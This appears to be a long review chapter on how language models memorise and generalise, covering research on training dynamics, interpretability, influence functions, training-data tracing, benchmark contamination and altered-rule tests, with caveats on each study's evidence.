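Unlike the arithmetic networks, which had one rule to find, a language model learns many patterns at once, and several may apply to the same prompt. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested checkpoints of Olmo 3 on prompts where a superficial pattern competes with the real task. One prompt contains 32 solved arithmetic problems whose answers are 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by a question such as "68 − 62 = ?". A model that continues the count answers 33 instead of the correct 6.

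The 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 got 81% of these questions right after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Wen and colleagues call such reversals mode-hopping. They scored each question by comparing the probabilities of the two answers, so 0% means that the model always gave the next number in the count a higher probability, not that it had lost the ability to subtract.

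The same thing happened on other tests and in a second family of models, Apertus. One test labels favourable film reviews "negative" and unfavourable ones "positive", and checks whether the model follows the reversed labels. Another uses a well-known puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The ball costs $0.05, but the tempting answer is $0.10. The 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 favoured the tempting answer for most of its training.

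Wen and colleagues ruled out several simpler explanations:

- Scores on ten ordinary datasets were stable across training, so the models weren't simply erratic on every test.
- The swings also appeared in the difference between the two probabilities, so they didn't come from counting answers as right or wrong.
- One more training step hardly changed the results, even with a very high learning rate.
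- Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings but didn't eliminate them.

The team attributes this to the model's limited capacity. The model learns superficial patterns early in training, and the circuits that do the real task must then compete with them. The text in each stretch of training may determine which prevail. To test this, the team selected data from stretches that had made the original model better or worse at the counting test, and trained an intermediate checkpoint further on each selection. Test performance settled at a higher level with the first selection and a lower level with the second, while randomly selected data produced the usual swings.

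This experiment supports the claim about data, but Wen and colleagues call it small and preliminary, and it used only one test. The claim about capacity is more speculative, since they didn't measure what the weights were storing. The result is also odd, because Olmo 3 trained on this data in random order, so two stretches of 20 billion tokens should have almost the same composition. If small differences between them can move a score from 81% to 0%, the two ways of answering must be very evenly matched.

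These are also toy tests, so they provide limited evidence about the model as a whole. A checkpoint that did well on one test often did badly on another. Even between two sets of film reviews with reversed labels, the correlation in scores across checkpoints was only 0.43, and between film reviews and topic classification it was close to zero. Continuing a count also differs from reciting a stored passage, because counting is a general pattern too. The results are therefore better evidence that a model can switch between patterns than that it switches between rules and stored text.

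The tests did have some practical value. Wen and colleagues picked one checkpoint that did well on them and one that did badly, and gave both further training in mathematics. The checkpoint that had done well then scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, while the other scored 29.8%. It also beat the final checkpoint from pre-training. However, all of these checkpoints come from a single training run.

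### Larger models and invented facts

In Wen and colleagues' tests, larger models chose the real task more often, but this advantage disappeared among models trained with the same amount of computation. *Latent Taxonomies* (Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues, 2026) found a case in which larger models generalised less.

Researchers invented eight entities, with names such as "bisder" and "ruper", and arranged them in a family tree in which closer relatives share more properties. They then continued the pre-training of Pythia and OLMo 2 models on ordinary text mixed with sentences about these entities. No sentence described the tree, so a model could learn it only from which entities shared properties. One extra property, "chubbles bragely", appeared only with bisder. A model that had learned the categories should also give this property a higher probability for ruper, bisder's closest relative.

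The models did extend the property this way, and more strongly than they extended similar properties from distant relatives. When Sobotka and colleagues removed the shared properties from the training sentences, the difference disappeared. The models had therefore learned categories that the text never stated.

But this difference was greatest in the smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, and generally smaller in larger ones, up to 2.8 billion. The larger models memorised the stated facts faster but were slower to extend properties within a category. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that a small model can't store every fact separately in the time available, so it benefits more from representing the categories than a larger model, which can store the facts quickly. This resembles the race that Song and Ye measured, although the evidence here is less direct.

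All the models trained on the same number of invented facts, but developers usually train larger models on more text, so the larger models might have caught up with more exposure. Each model size also kept the learning rate of its original training run, which could explain some of the difference. The result is therefore a reason for caution when adding a small amount of new information to a large model, not evidence that larger models generalise worse overall. In the same study, models with more pre-training learned the categories better.

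### Which comes first?

Morris and colleagues write that models memorise until their capacity is full and then begin to generalise. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) argue in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* that generalisation comes first. The two claims need not conflict, because they describe different comparisons. Morris and colleagues compared models after long training on datasets of different sizes, while Wang and colleagues followed models through training on a fixed dataset.

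Wang and colleagues used an invented language of 60 tokens in six categories. Each sentence has one token from each of categories A to E, in that order, and a token from the sixth category at the beginning or end. A model that has learned nothing needs 35.4 bits to encode a sentence, and one that has learned the grammar perfectly needs 20.9. A model can get below 20.9 bits on its training sentences only by storing information about those sentences.

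Early in training, loss on training and held-out sentences fell together towards 20.9 bits. Later, the two larger models' loss fell below that level on training sentences but rose on held-out ones. The smallest model's loss stayed close to 20.9 bits on both.

Capacity is a plausible reason for the difference between the models. The training set contained half of the 100,000 possible sequences from A to E. Recording which half takes one bit per sequence, or 100,000 bits. The parameter counts below are estimates from the models' layer sizes, and the capacities assume Morris and colleagues' figure of 3.6 bits per parameter.

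| Model | Parameters | Capacity (bits) | Late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | about 2,000 | 7,000 | Still follows the grammar |
| Middle | about 30,000 | 110,000 | Stores some sentences, generalises somewhat worse |
| Largest | about 200,000 | 720,000 | Stores much more, generalises much worse |

This is only a rough check, because the figure of 3.6 comes from different data. With Song and Ye's lower figure of 0.785, the middle model would be too small to store everything, but the largest would still have room. Either way, the final results roughly match Morris and colleagues' account, even though all three models started by learning the grammar.

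In *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, Pham (2026) found a similar effect of dataset size in diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. Models trained on more images produced fewer copies and more new images. Larger models needed more training images before this happened.

Models sometimes memorise before they generalise, as in grokking. The order probably depends on the type of rule. In Wang and colleagues' language, each token appears in many combinations, so even early updates can teach a model which tokens behave alike. The angle method for modular addition is harder to find, and storing answers can be faster. Wang and colleagues also trained without weight decay, which may have strengthened the later shift towards memorisation.

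That shift also took a lot of repetition. In another of their experiments, with 8,000 training sequences, the largest model had learned the categories after 300 updates, or about 2.4 passes over the data. The categories had begun to break down by update 76,000, after about 600 passes. Olmo 3 trained on most of its web pages no more than once. If large language models behave similarly, they mostly learn patterns from such pages and store only passages that appear on many pages.

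## What do trained models draw on when they answer?

A language model can answer a question correctly by recalling the answer, applying a general rule, or combining the two, and the answer alone usually doesn't show which it did. To find out, researchers mainly examine the calculation inside the network or look for the training documents that made the answer more likely.

### Reading a game board from a network

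Researchers test what the lists of numbers inside a transformer encode by training a small separate program, called a probe, to predict some fact from them. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the numbers contain that fact in some form.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used probes on Othello-GPT, a small GPT trained on the board game Othello, in which each move places a disc and flips some of the opponent's discs. The training data contained only lists of moves, without the rules or a picture of the board, so the squares were just 60 arbitrary tokens. After training on 20 million randomly generated games, the model predicted an illegal move only about 0.01% of the time.

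Li and colleagues trained another version of the model without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves. It still nearly always predicted legal moves in games with that opening, so recalling whole games can't explain its performance.

The probes classified each square as empty or holding a black or white disc, with an error rate of about 1.7%. But this accuracy doesn't show that the model uses the information, and the probe itself might be computing much of it. The team therefore changed the model's internal numbers until the probe's output matched a different board, for example one with a single disc flipped. The model's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board, so it was using this information to choose moves.

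### Following a calculation

When a language model processes ordinary text, researchers don't know in advance what to look for inside it, and most of its individual numbers respond to many unrelated things. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic replaced part of Claude 3.5 Haiku with "features", many of which respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas. They traced which features activated which others for a given prompt, then tested the result by changing the features in the original model.

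In one test, the team asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Texas became active and, together with features for capitals, led to "Austin". When the team replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The model had therefore used Texas as an intermediate step, although the team also found a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. The model presumably recalled that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas, but it combined the two facts while answering.

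The team found that the model used two parallel calculations to add 36 and 59. One estimated the sum, and the other worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95. The second calculation resembles a lookup table, but a table of 100 digit pairs is enough to find the last digit when adding any two whole numbers. Some of the same features were active when the model worked out the year of a journal volume in a citation.

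When the model was asked how it had reached its answer, it described carrying the 1, the method taught in school. A model's own explanation is therefore poor evidence of how it calculates. The tracing method also has limits. The substitute leaves part of the calculation unexplained, and the team says the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2025) reports an even more fragmented method. The researchers identified the individual neurons (numbers computed inside a layer) that matter for arithmetic in several language models, including versions of Llama 3. Each neuron responded to a narrow pattern. For 226 − 68, for example, one neuron raised the probability of every answer between 150 and 180. Other neurons responded to other patterns in the numbers, and enough of them supported the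 correct answer, 158, to make it the most likely. When the researchers switched off the neurons for one pattern, the model got worse mainly at problems that fit that pattern.

They call this a "bag of heuristics". It is neither a stored list of sums nor the single compact method that small networks learned for modular addition. A rule about answers between 150 and 180 applies to a huge number of problems, but the model needs many such rules and will make mistakes where they leave gaps. Not all researchers agree with this account. The title of Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, suggests a method closer to the one the small networks learned.

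### Removing the weights used for recitation

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked for a difference between recall and reasoning in the weights themselves. They measured curvature, which is how sharply the loss bends upwards when the weights move slightly in a particular direction (a fixed combination of changes to many weights).

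Suppose a model has stored 1,000 passages, each with its own direction. Disturbing one of these directions might add 5 bits to the loss on its passage and nothing to the others, which raises the average loss by 0.005 bits. Disturbing a direction that all 1,000 passages use might add only 0.5 bits to each, but this raises the average by 0.5 bits. The average loss is therefore almost flat along a direction used for a single passage and much steeper along a shared one.

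To find the flat directions, the team wrote each table of weights $W$ as a sum of simple components:

$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\, u_i v_j^{\top}$$

Here $v_j$ is a pattern in the numbers entering the layer, $u_i$ is a pattern in the gradients at its output, and $C_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection between them. The average curvature of a component is approximately $\lambda_i \mu_j$, where $\lambda_i$ and $\mu_j$ measure how strongly $u_i$ and $v_j$ occur across a sample of about 20 million tokens.

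The team removed the flattest components from parts of three layers in the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 and kept the steepest, which accounted for 60% of the total curvature. The share of memorised training passages in a test set that the model could reproduce fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. For a separate set of historical quotations, it fell from 99.9% to 16.1%.

Other abilities declined much less, and some not at all:

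| Task | Share of the original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The two rows on factual questions show that the edited model could still find an answer in a text and report it, so it had mainly lost access to stored facts. Accuracy fell most on rarer kinds of facts. It dropped by 78% for the names of companies' chief executives but hardly changed for countries' largest cities.

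The damage to arithmetic was also specific. In one word problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model followed the same steps as the original model and correctly reached 20 + 80 + 160, but added these to get 220 instead of 260.

This fits the narrow rules that Nikankin and colleagues describe, because each rule would use weights that matter for few other texts. But Merullo and colleagues point out that a precise general method could also depend on rarely used weights. Poor arithmetic after the edit therefore doesn't prove that the model had memorised sums.

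The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, raising perplexity from 19.0 to 22.8. This means the removed components weren't used only for recall. The team doesn't claim to have erased the memorised passages. Further training might bring them back, much as fine-tuning brought back passages from copyrighted books.

An image classifier provided a cleaner test, because 10% of its training images had random labels, which it could only memorise. The same kind of edit cut its recall of the random labels from 81.6% to 3.5%. The model then gave the true label for 66.5% of these images, up from 10.5%, and its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. The network had evidently already learned the general patterns, but the stored labels had been overriding them.

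### Accurate predictions without the underlying law

A model that predicts new cases well may still not have learned the rule a scientist would use. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits. It learned to predict the planets' positions very accurately, including in systems it had not trained on.

Newton's law explains such orbits with a force between two masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ at a distance $r$:

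$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $G$ is a constant. To test whether the model had learned anything like this, the team fine-tuned it to predict the forces on planets. If it already represented the law, a little extra training should have been enough. Its force predictions were poor, however, and a program that searched for a formula to describe them did not recover Newton's. It found different formulas for different samples of solar systems.

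The model had still learned something general, because it could predict orbits it had never seen. Astronomers before Newton also predicted planetary motion from regularities in the shapes and timing of orbits. Training did not require the model to represent force, so it did not favor Newton's law over other rules that predicted positions equally well.

Vafa and colleagues also tested models trained on Othello. These tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. This suggests that such a model may keep mainly the details it needs for the next move, which is consistent with the earlier finding that Othello-GPT uses a representation of the board. Fine-tuning tests show which knowledge a model most readily applies to a new task, so a model that fails one may still have some of the knowledge.

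### Estimating the influence of a document

Researchers can also study which training documents an answer depends on. Retraining a large model without each document in turn would take far too much computation. Instead, they can use influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s, to estimate how the probability of an answer would change if one document counted slightly more in training.

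Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, give the influence of a document $z$ as

$$\mathcal{I}_f(z) = -\nabla f(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z, \theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $L$ is the loss on the document, and $f$ is the logarithm of the probability of the answer. The gradient of $L$ shows how extra emphasis on the document would push the weights, and the gradient of $f$ shows how a change in the weights would affect the answer. $H$ describes the curvature of the loss on the whole training set. Where this is steep, the other documents hold the weights more firmly in place.

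Suppose a model has a single weight, that raising it by one unit would raise $f$ by 2 and change the document's loss by −3, and that $H$ is 6. The influence is −2 × 1/6 × (−3) = 1. If moving the weight away from its current value raised the loss on the other documents ten times as much, $H$ would be 60 and the influence only 0.1.

A real model has billions of weights, so its $H$ is far too large to compute. Grosse and colleagues used an approximation that made the method practical for models with up to 52 billion weights. On their scale, a score of 1 means adding one more copy of a text to the training data would multiply the probability of the whole answer by about 2.7.

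Scores above 0.1 were rare. In the eight cases Grosse and colleagues plotted for the largest model, no text scored above 1, which is far too little to account for an entire answer. Still, in a model with 22 billion parameters, the top 1% of texts supplied between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the question. They conclude that typical answers don't come from memorising a handful of texts.

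This is good evidence against copying from a few rare documents, but weaker evidence against recall of repeated text, because a single copy of a widely repeated text gets a score near zero, as it does with counterfactual memorisation.

The most influential texts also changed with model size. In one test, an AI assistant rejected a proposed trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, partly because it would encourage "a race to the bottom". For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential text was about parody and shared little with the answer except that phrase. For the 52-billion-parameter model, it was an article about designing safe goals for AI systems. Larger models were also more influenced by relevant texts in other languages.

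The change was smaller for simple facts. For the prompt "Inflation is often measured using" and the answer "the Consumer Price Index", the top texts for both models contained the answer in nearly the same words.

Even the largest models generalised poorly in one respect. A text noticeably influenced their answers only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer, whereas a person who has understood a fact can use it in either direction. For example, a sentence that names a country and then its capital should help a model complete "The capital of this country is", while one that names the capital first should help very little.

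Influence functions describe only small changes around the finished weights. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that the method probably misses larger reorganisations during training, such as the formation of new circuits. Their calculation also leaves out the attention weights, which induction heads use for copying.

### Documents behind facts and documents behind reasoning

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used the same method to compare factual questions with simple mathematics. They tested two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions involved doing two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, finding the slope of a line between two points,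 or solving simple equations.

Ranking every pre-training document for one question would take about as much computation as pre-training the model, so the team scored a sample of 5 million documents of 512 tokens each. For each question, they searched the 500 most influential documents for the answer. For the smaller model, they found the answers to 55% of the factual questions but only two of the 40 reasoning questions (5%, although the paper gives 7.4%). For the larger model, they found the answers to 30% of the factual questions and none of the reasoning questions.

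The sample did contain answers to many of the reasoning steps. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the team found such answers in documents outside the top 500. The models had therefore trained on some of these answers, but the documents containing them had relatively little influence.

The influential documents tended to show how to solve the problem. For the slope questions, many contained the formula

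$$m = \frac{y_2 - y_1}{x_2 - x_1}$$

or program code that implements it. Such documents were among the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger one. Documents from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, appeared near the top about ten times as often as their share of the training data would predict.

A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others that used different numbers. Factual questions mostly showed no such correlation, since a page about Mount Everest doesn't help with the opening date of a library. To check whether similar wording could explain the correlation, Ruis and colleagues wrote control questions that looked like the mathematical ones but required no reasoning. The correlation mostly disappeared with these questions, though the format of the worked steps did explain some of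 the original correlation.

The main weakness is that the team ranked only a sample of documents, which might have missed a few rare ones that the models rely on. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely because the top documents were so clearly relevant, and because subtracting and multiplying small numbers should hardly require rare documents. Their argument is persuasive for these easy tasks, but it may not extend to harder problems that few documents cover.

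Their estimates also passed a direct test on a smaller scale. The team removed the documents they had estimated to be most influential from a set of fine-tuning data and retrained a model. Its accuracy fell much more than when they removed the same number of documents at random. They could not repeat this test for pre-training.

These results may seem to conflict with Merullo and colleagues' finding that arithmetic depends on much the same kind of weights as memorised text, but a collection of narrow rules could explain both. Each rule might use only a few specialised weights, yet the model could learn it from documents containing many different sums. This is a guess, because the studies used different models and neither tested whether the results are connected.

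### Comparing answers with phrase counts

Counting phrases is much cheaper than computing gradients. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, tested whether models give higher probabilities to answers that often appear alongside words from the question. They used the Pythia models, whose training corpus is public, and first paired phrases in questions with related phrases in the answers. For a question phrase $q$ and an answer phrase $a$, they estimated

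$$P(a \mid q) = \frac{\text{number of documents containing both } q \text{ and } a}{\text{number of occurrences of } q}$$

If $q$ occurs 1,000 times and 50 documents contain both phrases, the estimate is 5%. The researchers then checked whether the models ranked the phrase pairs in the same order as these estimates.

The link was strongest on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, with a rank correlation above 0.35 for three-word phrases. TriviaQA was also the only task where the correlation rose with model size. The team found no significant correlation for translation or GSM8K, a set of school math problems. In translation, larger models produced more phrase pairs that never appear together in the training data.

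Wang and colleagues interpret a high correlation as memorisation and a low one as generalisation. The first interpretation is plausible for facts, but the second is doubtful because a model that guessed at random would also have a correlation near zero. The Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of the GSM8K problems, so these results are weak evidence about how a capable model does mathematics.

The team also had GPT-4o rewrite the models' instructions in wording that was either more or less common in the training data. All five models tested did better on TriviaQA with the more common wording. OLMo 7B, for example, scored 36.4% with the more common wording and 29.8% with the less common. On GSM8K, scores were higher with the less common wording, but by no more than 1.6 percentage points. Recall of facts therefore seems to depend partly on whether a prompt's wording resembles the training text,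 though the team tested only one pair of instructions for each task.

### Finding matching passages

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches for exact matches between a model's answer and its entire training data, including the data used after pre-training. For the largest model the tool covers, the training data contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

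Because reading the whole corpus for every answer would take far too long, the tool uses an index that lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that begins there. The tool can then find any phrase quickly, much as a person finds a word in a dictionary. If the exact phrase is missing, the neighbouring entries show how much of its beginning occurs in the corpus. The average search takes about 4.5 seconds.

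The tool finds the longest matching stretch from each starting point in an answer, then drops any that lie within longer matches. It keeps only the stretches made up of the least common words, and the number it keeps is limited to 5% of the number of tokens in the answer, or at most 23 stretches for a typical answer of 458 tokens. Because of this filtering, the proportion of highlighted text doesn't measure how much a model copied.

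A match can be useful without proving where an answer came from. In one example, a model writing in the style of Tolkien produced the phrase "I'm going on an adventure", which the tool matched to a piece of fan fiction. The line also appears in a film of *The Hobbit*, so the model may have learned it from many other pages. In another example, a model correctly answered that there are 210 ways to choose four things from ten. The same calculation appeared word for word in its post-training data, but a model that worked it out would have written the same thing.

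Liu and colleagues warn that users shouldn't treat the matching documents as causes of the answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that the process identifies memorised content. Its example is a biography of the singer Celine Dion, with matches such as "Born on March 30, 1968, in". Almost any correct biography might contain that phrase. "Charlemagne, Quebec, Canada, Dion began" is slightly better evidence of memorisation, because it also matches how another writer moved from her birthplace to her career.

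Exact matching also misses a lot. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) points out that a different quotation mark or line break is enough to hide a copy, so a count of exact matches is only a minimum. A count of zero needs checking, since a faulty search also finds nothing. Exact matching misses translations too. Ruis and colleagues often found the answer to an English question in influential documents written in Spanish or Portuguese.

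A model that copied a program and changed only the names could appear to have written something new. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested whether OLMoTrace could find the source of code after someone had renamed its variables and functions. OLMoTrace did well on pieces of seven tokens, which rarely contained a renamed item. On pieces longer than 15 tokens, it did much worse than a competing method, because each new name broke the code into short stretches that also occur in many other programs.

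## Do learned skills carry over to problems that were not in the training data?

Language models can solve many problems that were not in their training data, but their accuracy often drops when a problem looks unfamiliar. Many models from 2023 and 2024 lost a lot of accuracy, though the strongest lost much less. To measure the drop, researchers need problems that are new to the model, which are hard to get.

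### Contamination

Contamination means that test questions or their answers were in the training data. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 40 of a test's 100 questions and can solve half of the other 60. It would score 70% on the test but only 50% on new questions of the same difficulty. Developers commonly delete training documents that share long strings of words with well-known tests, but this misses paraphrases and translations.

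SWE-bench Verified, a popular test of programming ability, illustrates the problem. It consists of 500 real issues from 12 open-source Python projects. For each issue, the model gets its description and the code from before the human fix, and must write a change that passes hidden tests. The projects and their fixes are public, and many developers train models on such code.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on this benchmark in February 2026. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) about each task over 15 turns. For certain tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash did this when given only the task's ID.

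Many of the hidden tests were also faulty. OpenAI had engineers review 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, did not solve consistently, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. One problem can be solved only by writing a function named `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentions. A good programmer would probably fail it, while a model trained on the fix could pass. OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks it considered almost impossible. In one of these, the model's written reasoning included a parameter that the task required but didn't clearly specify, along with the software version that introduced it.

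A programmer who had read the release notes would know about that parameter too, so contamination isn't always easy to distinguish from useful knowledge. The audit also doesn't show how much contamination raised the scores, since a model that can reproduce some of the fixes may not have seen most of them.

OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder cases of contamination. OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of the tasks in that test are broken as well. Epoch AI, a research institute, now labels the older test "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

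Outsiders usually can't search a model's training data, so they look for indirect signs of contamination. Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, tested eight open code models on 19 benchmarks. They reworded the questions or renamed the variables in five increasingly heavy steps, and measured the largest drop in performance between one step and the next:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \max_j\,(m_j - m_{j+1})$$

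where $m_j$ is the average performance at step $j$. If the scores were 0.90, 0.88, 0.85, 0.30 and 0.28, the sensitivity would be 0.55. The idea is that a model that has memorised a question will fail abruptly once the wording changes enough, while one that has learned the skill will get worse gradually or not at all.

The model StarCoder had a sensitivity of about 0.8 on APPS, a set of programming problems in its training data, while most models stayed below 0.4 on most code generation tests. But StarCoder's training data also included CodeContest, another of these benchmarks, and its sensitivity there didn't stand out in the same way.

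High sensitivity can also mean that the model never learned the skill properly, as Djiré and colleagues acknowledge. Low sensitivity is ambiguous too. All the models had sensitivity scores below 0.1 on CVEFixes, a dataset of security flaws that researchers had suspected of contamination. The team takes this as a sign of generalisation, but a model that gave the same answer to every question would also score close to zero. They also suggest that a model trained on many copies of a text may tolerate small changes to it. The method can therefore identify suspicious cases but can't prove that a benchmark leaked.

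### Fresh questions of the same difficulty

Writing new questions avoids most of these difficulties. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K, the set of school maths problems mentioned earlier. They paid people to write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from language models.

The comparison works only if the two sets are equally hard. The team matched the number of steps and the size of the answers, then tested both sets on people. When shown four old problems and one new one, people picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, they solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones, so the new set may be slightly easier.

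The worst models scored about 8% lower on the new problems. Several families, including Phi and Mistral, did worse on them at almost every model size. The leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, showed little or no drop.

Even the models with large drops could solve new problems. Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, lost 6% but still solved more than half of GSM1k. Contamination had inflated its earlier score, but recall can't explain most of its correct answers.

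Contamination also doesn't explain the whole drop. Models that gave a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to lose more accuracy on the new problems, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. The Llemma models had trained on a few GSM8K problems, yet their accuracy barely fell. Another model's accuracy fell a lot even though it gave the old problems a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may train on very similar problems, or choose the checkpoint that does best on the benchmark. Either would raise a model's GSM8K score even if it had never seen the benchmark's questions.

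### The same questions with new names and numbers

An easier way to get new questions is to change old ones. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each, changing the names and numbers but not the steps needed to solve it. They also made harder versions with extra conditions, and versions with an irrelevant remark. In one of the latter, Oliver picks kiwis over three days, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. Some models subtracted those five from the total.

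| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0% | 41.4% | 8.9% | 11.2% |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92.0% | 88.3% | 63.4% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Changing the names mattered less than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models try to replicate reasoning steps from their training data and aren't capable of genuine logical reasoning. The table only weakly supports this general claim, because GPT-4o did equally well with new names and numbers, and o1-preview handled the extra conditions.

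The irrelevant remarks caused trouble for every model, but some of these remarks might mislead people too. One question asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. Someone used to school problems, where every number normally matters, might well subtract the donated items.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reanalysed the basic comparison for 20 of the 25 models. The 50 versions of a problem aren't independent tests of a model, because a hard template tends to produce 50 hard problems. Once they accounted for this, only 8 of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change. For a model that scores 80% on the 100 original problems, the standard error is about four percentage points, so a drop of a few points could be due to chance.

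The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals. When the team accounted for this, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight remaining models. For Phi-2, the change disappeared when the model wrote a short program and left the arithmetic to a computer, which suggests that the model could set up the new problems but made mistakes in the calculations. There were only two models for which the team found no better explanation than patterns copied from training data.

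A drop that is not statistically significant can still be real. At the usual 5% threshold, chance would produce about one significant result in 20 models, not eight. However, the results aren't independent, because the models all answered the same questions. The original team acknowledges that its results are not significant under a different test that other researchers prefer. There is good evidence that some small models from 2024 relied partly on familiar numbers or wording, but not that all language models did.

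More recent models handle changes in wording well. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) expanded the same 100 problems into 4,473 tests and ran them on four models, including o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both released in 2025. The stronger models were robust to paraphrases, spelling mistakes and unusual formatting. All four did badly when the prompt contained conflicting instructions or the question rested on an impossible premise. When the premise was impossible, they tended to calculate an answer instead of pointing that out.

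Most of these tests kept the original numbers and answers, so a model could still pass by recognising a reworded problem and recalling its answer. Their results are better evidence that recent models don't depend on exact wording than that they can solve new problems.

### Familiar tasks with altered rules

Changing the rules of a task makes recalled answers wrong, not just less useful. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues tested GPT-4 and other models on standard and altered versions of 11 tasks. One altered version swapped the starting positions of knights and bishops in chess, and another used a form of Python that counts list positions from one instead of zero.

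Addition in base 9 is a simple example. Base 9 has no digit 9, so "10" means nine. In 27 + 62, the last digits, 7 and 2, add up to nine, which gives a final digit of 0 and a carry of 1. Then 2 + 6 + 1 makes nine again, so the answer is 100. In base 10, it is 89. The procedure is the same in both bases, but a model that has learned that 7 and 2 always give a final digit of 9 will get base 9 wrong.

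The models did much better than chance on many of the altered tasks, but consistently worse than on the standard ones. Wu and colleagues used simple questions to check that the models had understood the changed rules, so misunderstanding doesn't explain most of the difference. In arithmetic, the models did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers often use, than in bases 9 and 11. This suggests that practice on a particular version of the task matters, as well as knowing the general procedure.

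The altered tasks may also be harder in themselves. People who have always added in base 10 would also be slower and make more mistakes in base 9, although they could usually get the right answer with more time. A model can also follow a common pattern instead of a rule it is able to follow, as in the mode-hopping of Olmo 3's checkpoints. The models in this study were all from 2023 and had been through post-training, so the results don't show how well a current model or a base model could do.

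### Facts that work in only one direction

Learned facts can be hard for a model to use in a new way. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 and Llama base models on invented facts of the form "A is B", such as that a certain person composed a certain piece of music. The models could often answer questions that gave A and asked for B, but when a question gave B and asked for A, their accuracy was close to zero, and they gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one.

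Next-token training explains much of this. When a sentence names the composer before the piece, the model learns to predict the piece from the composer, but the loss doesn't directly reward predicting the composer from the piece. The estimates of document influence described earlier showed the same dependence on order.

The researchers also tested real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. Web pages usually mention the celebrity first, so the model was trained much less on going from parent to celebrity.

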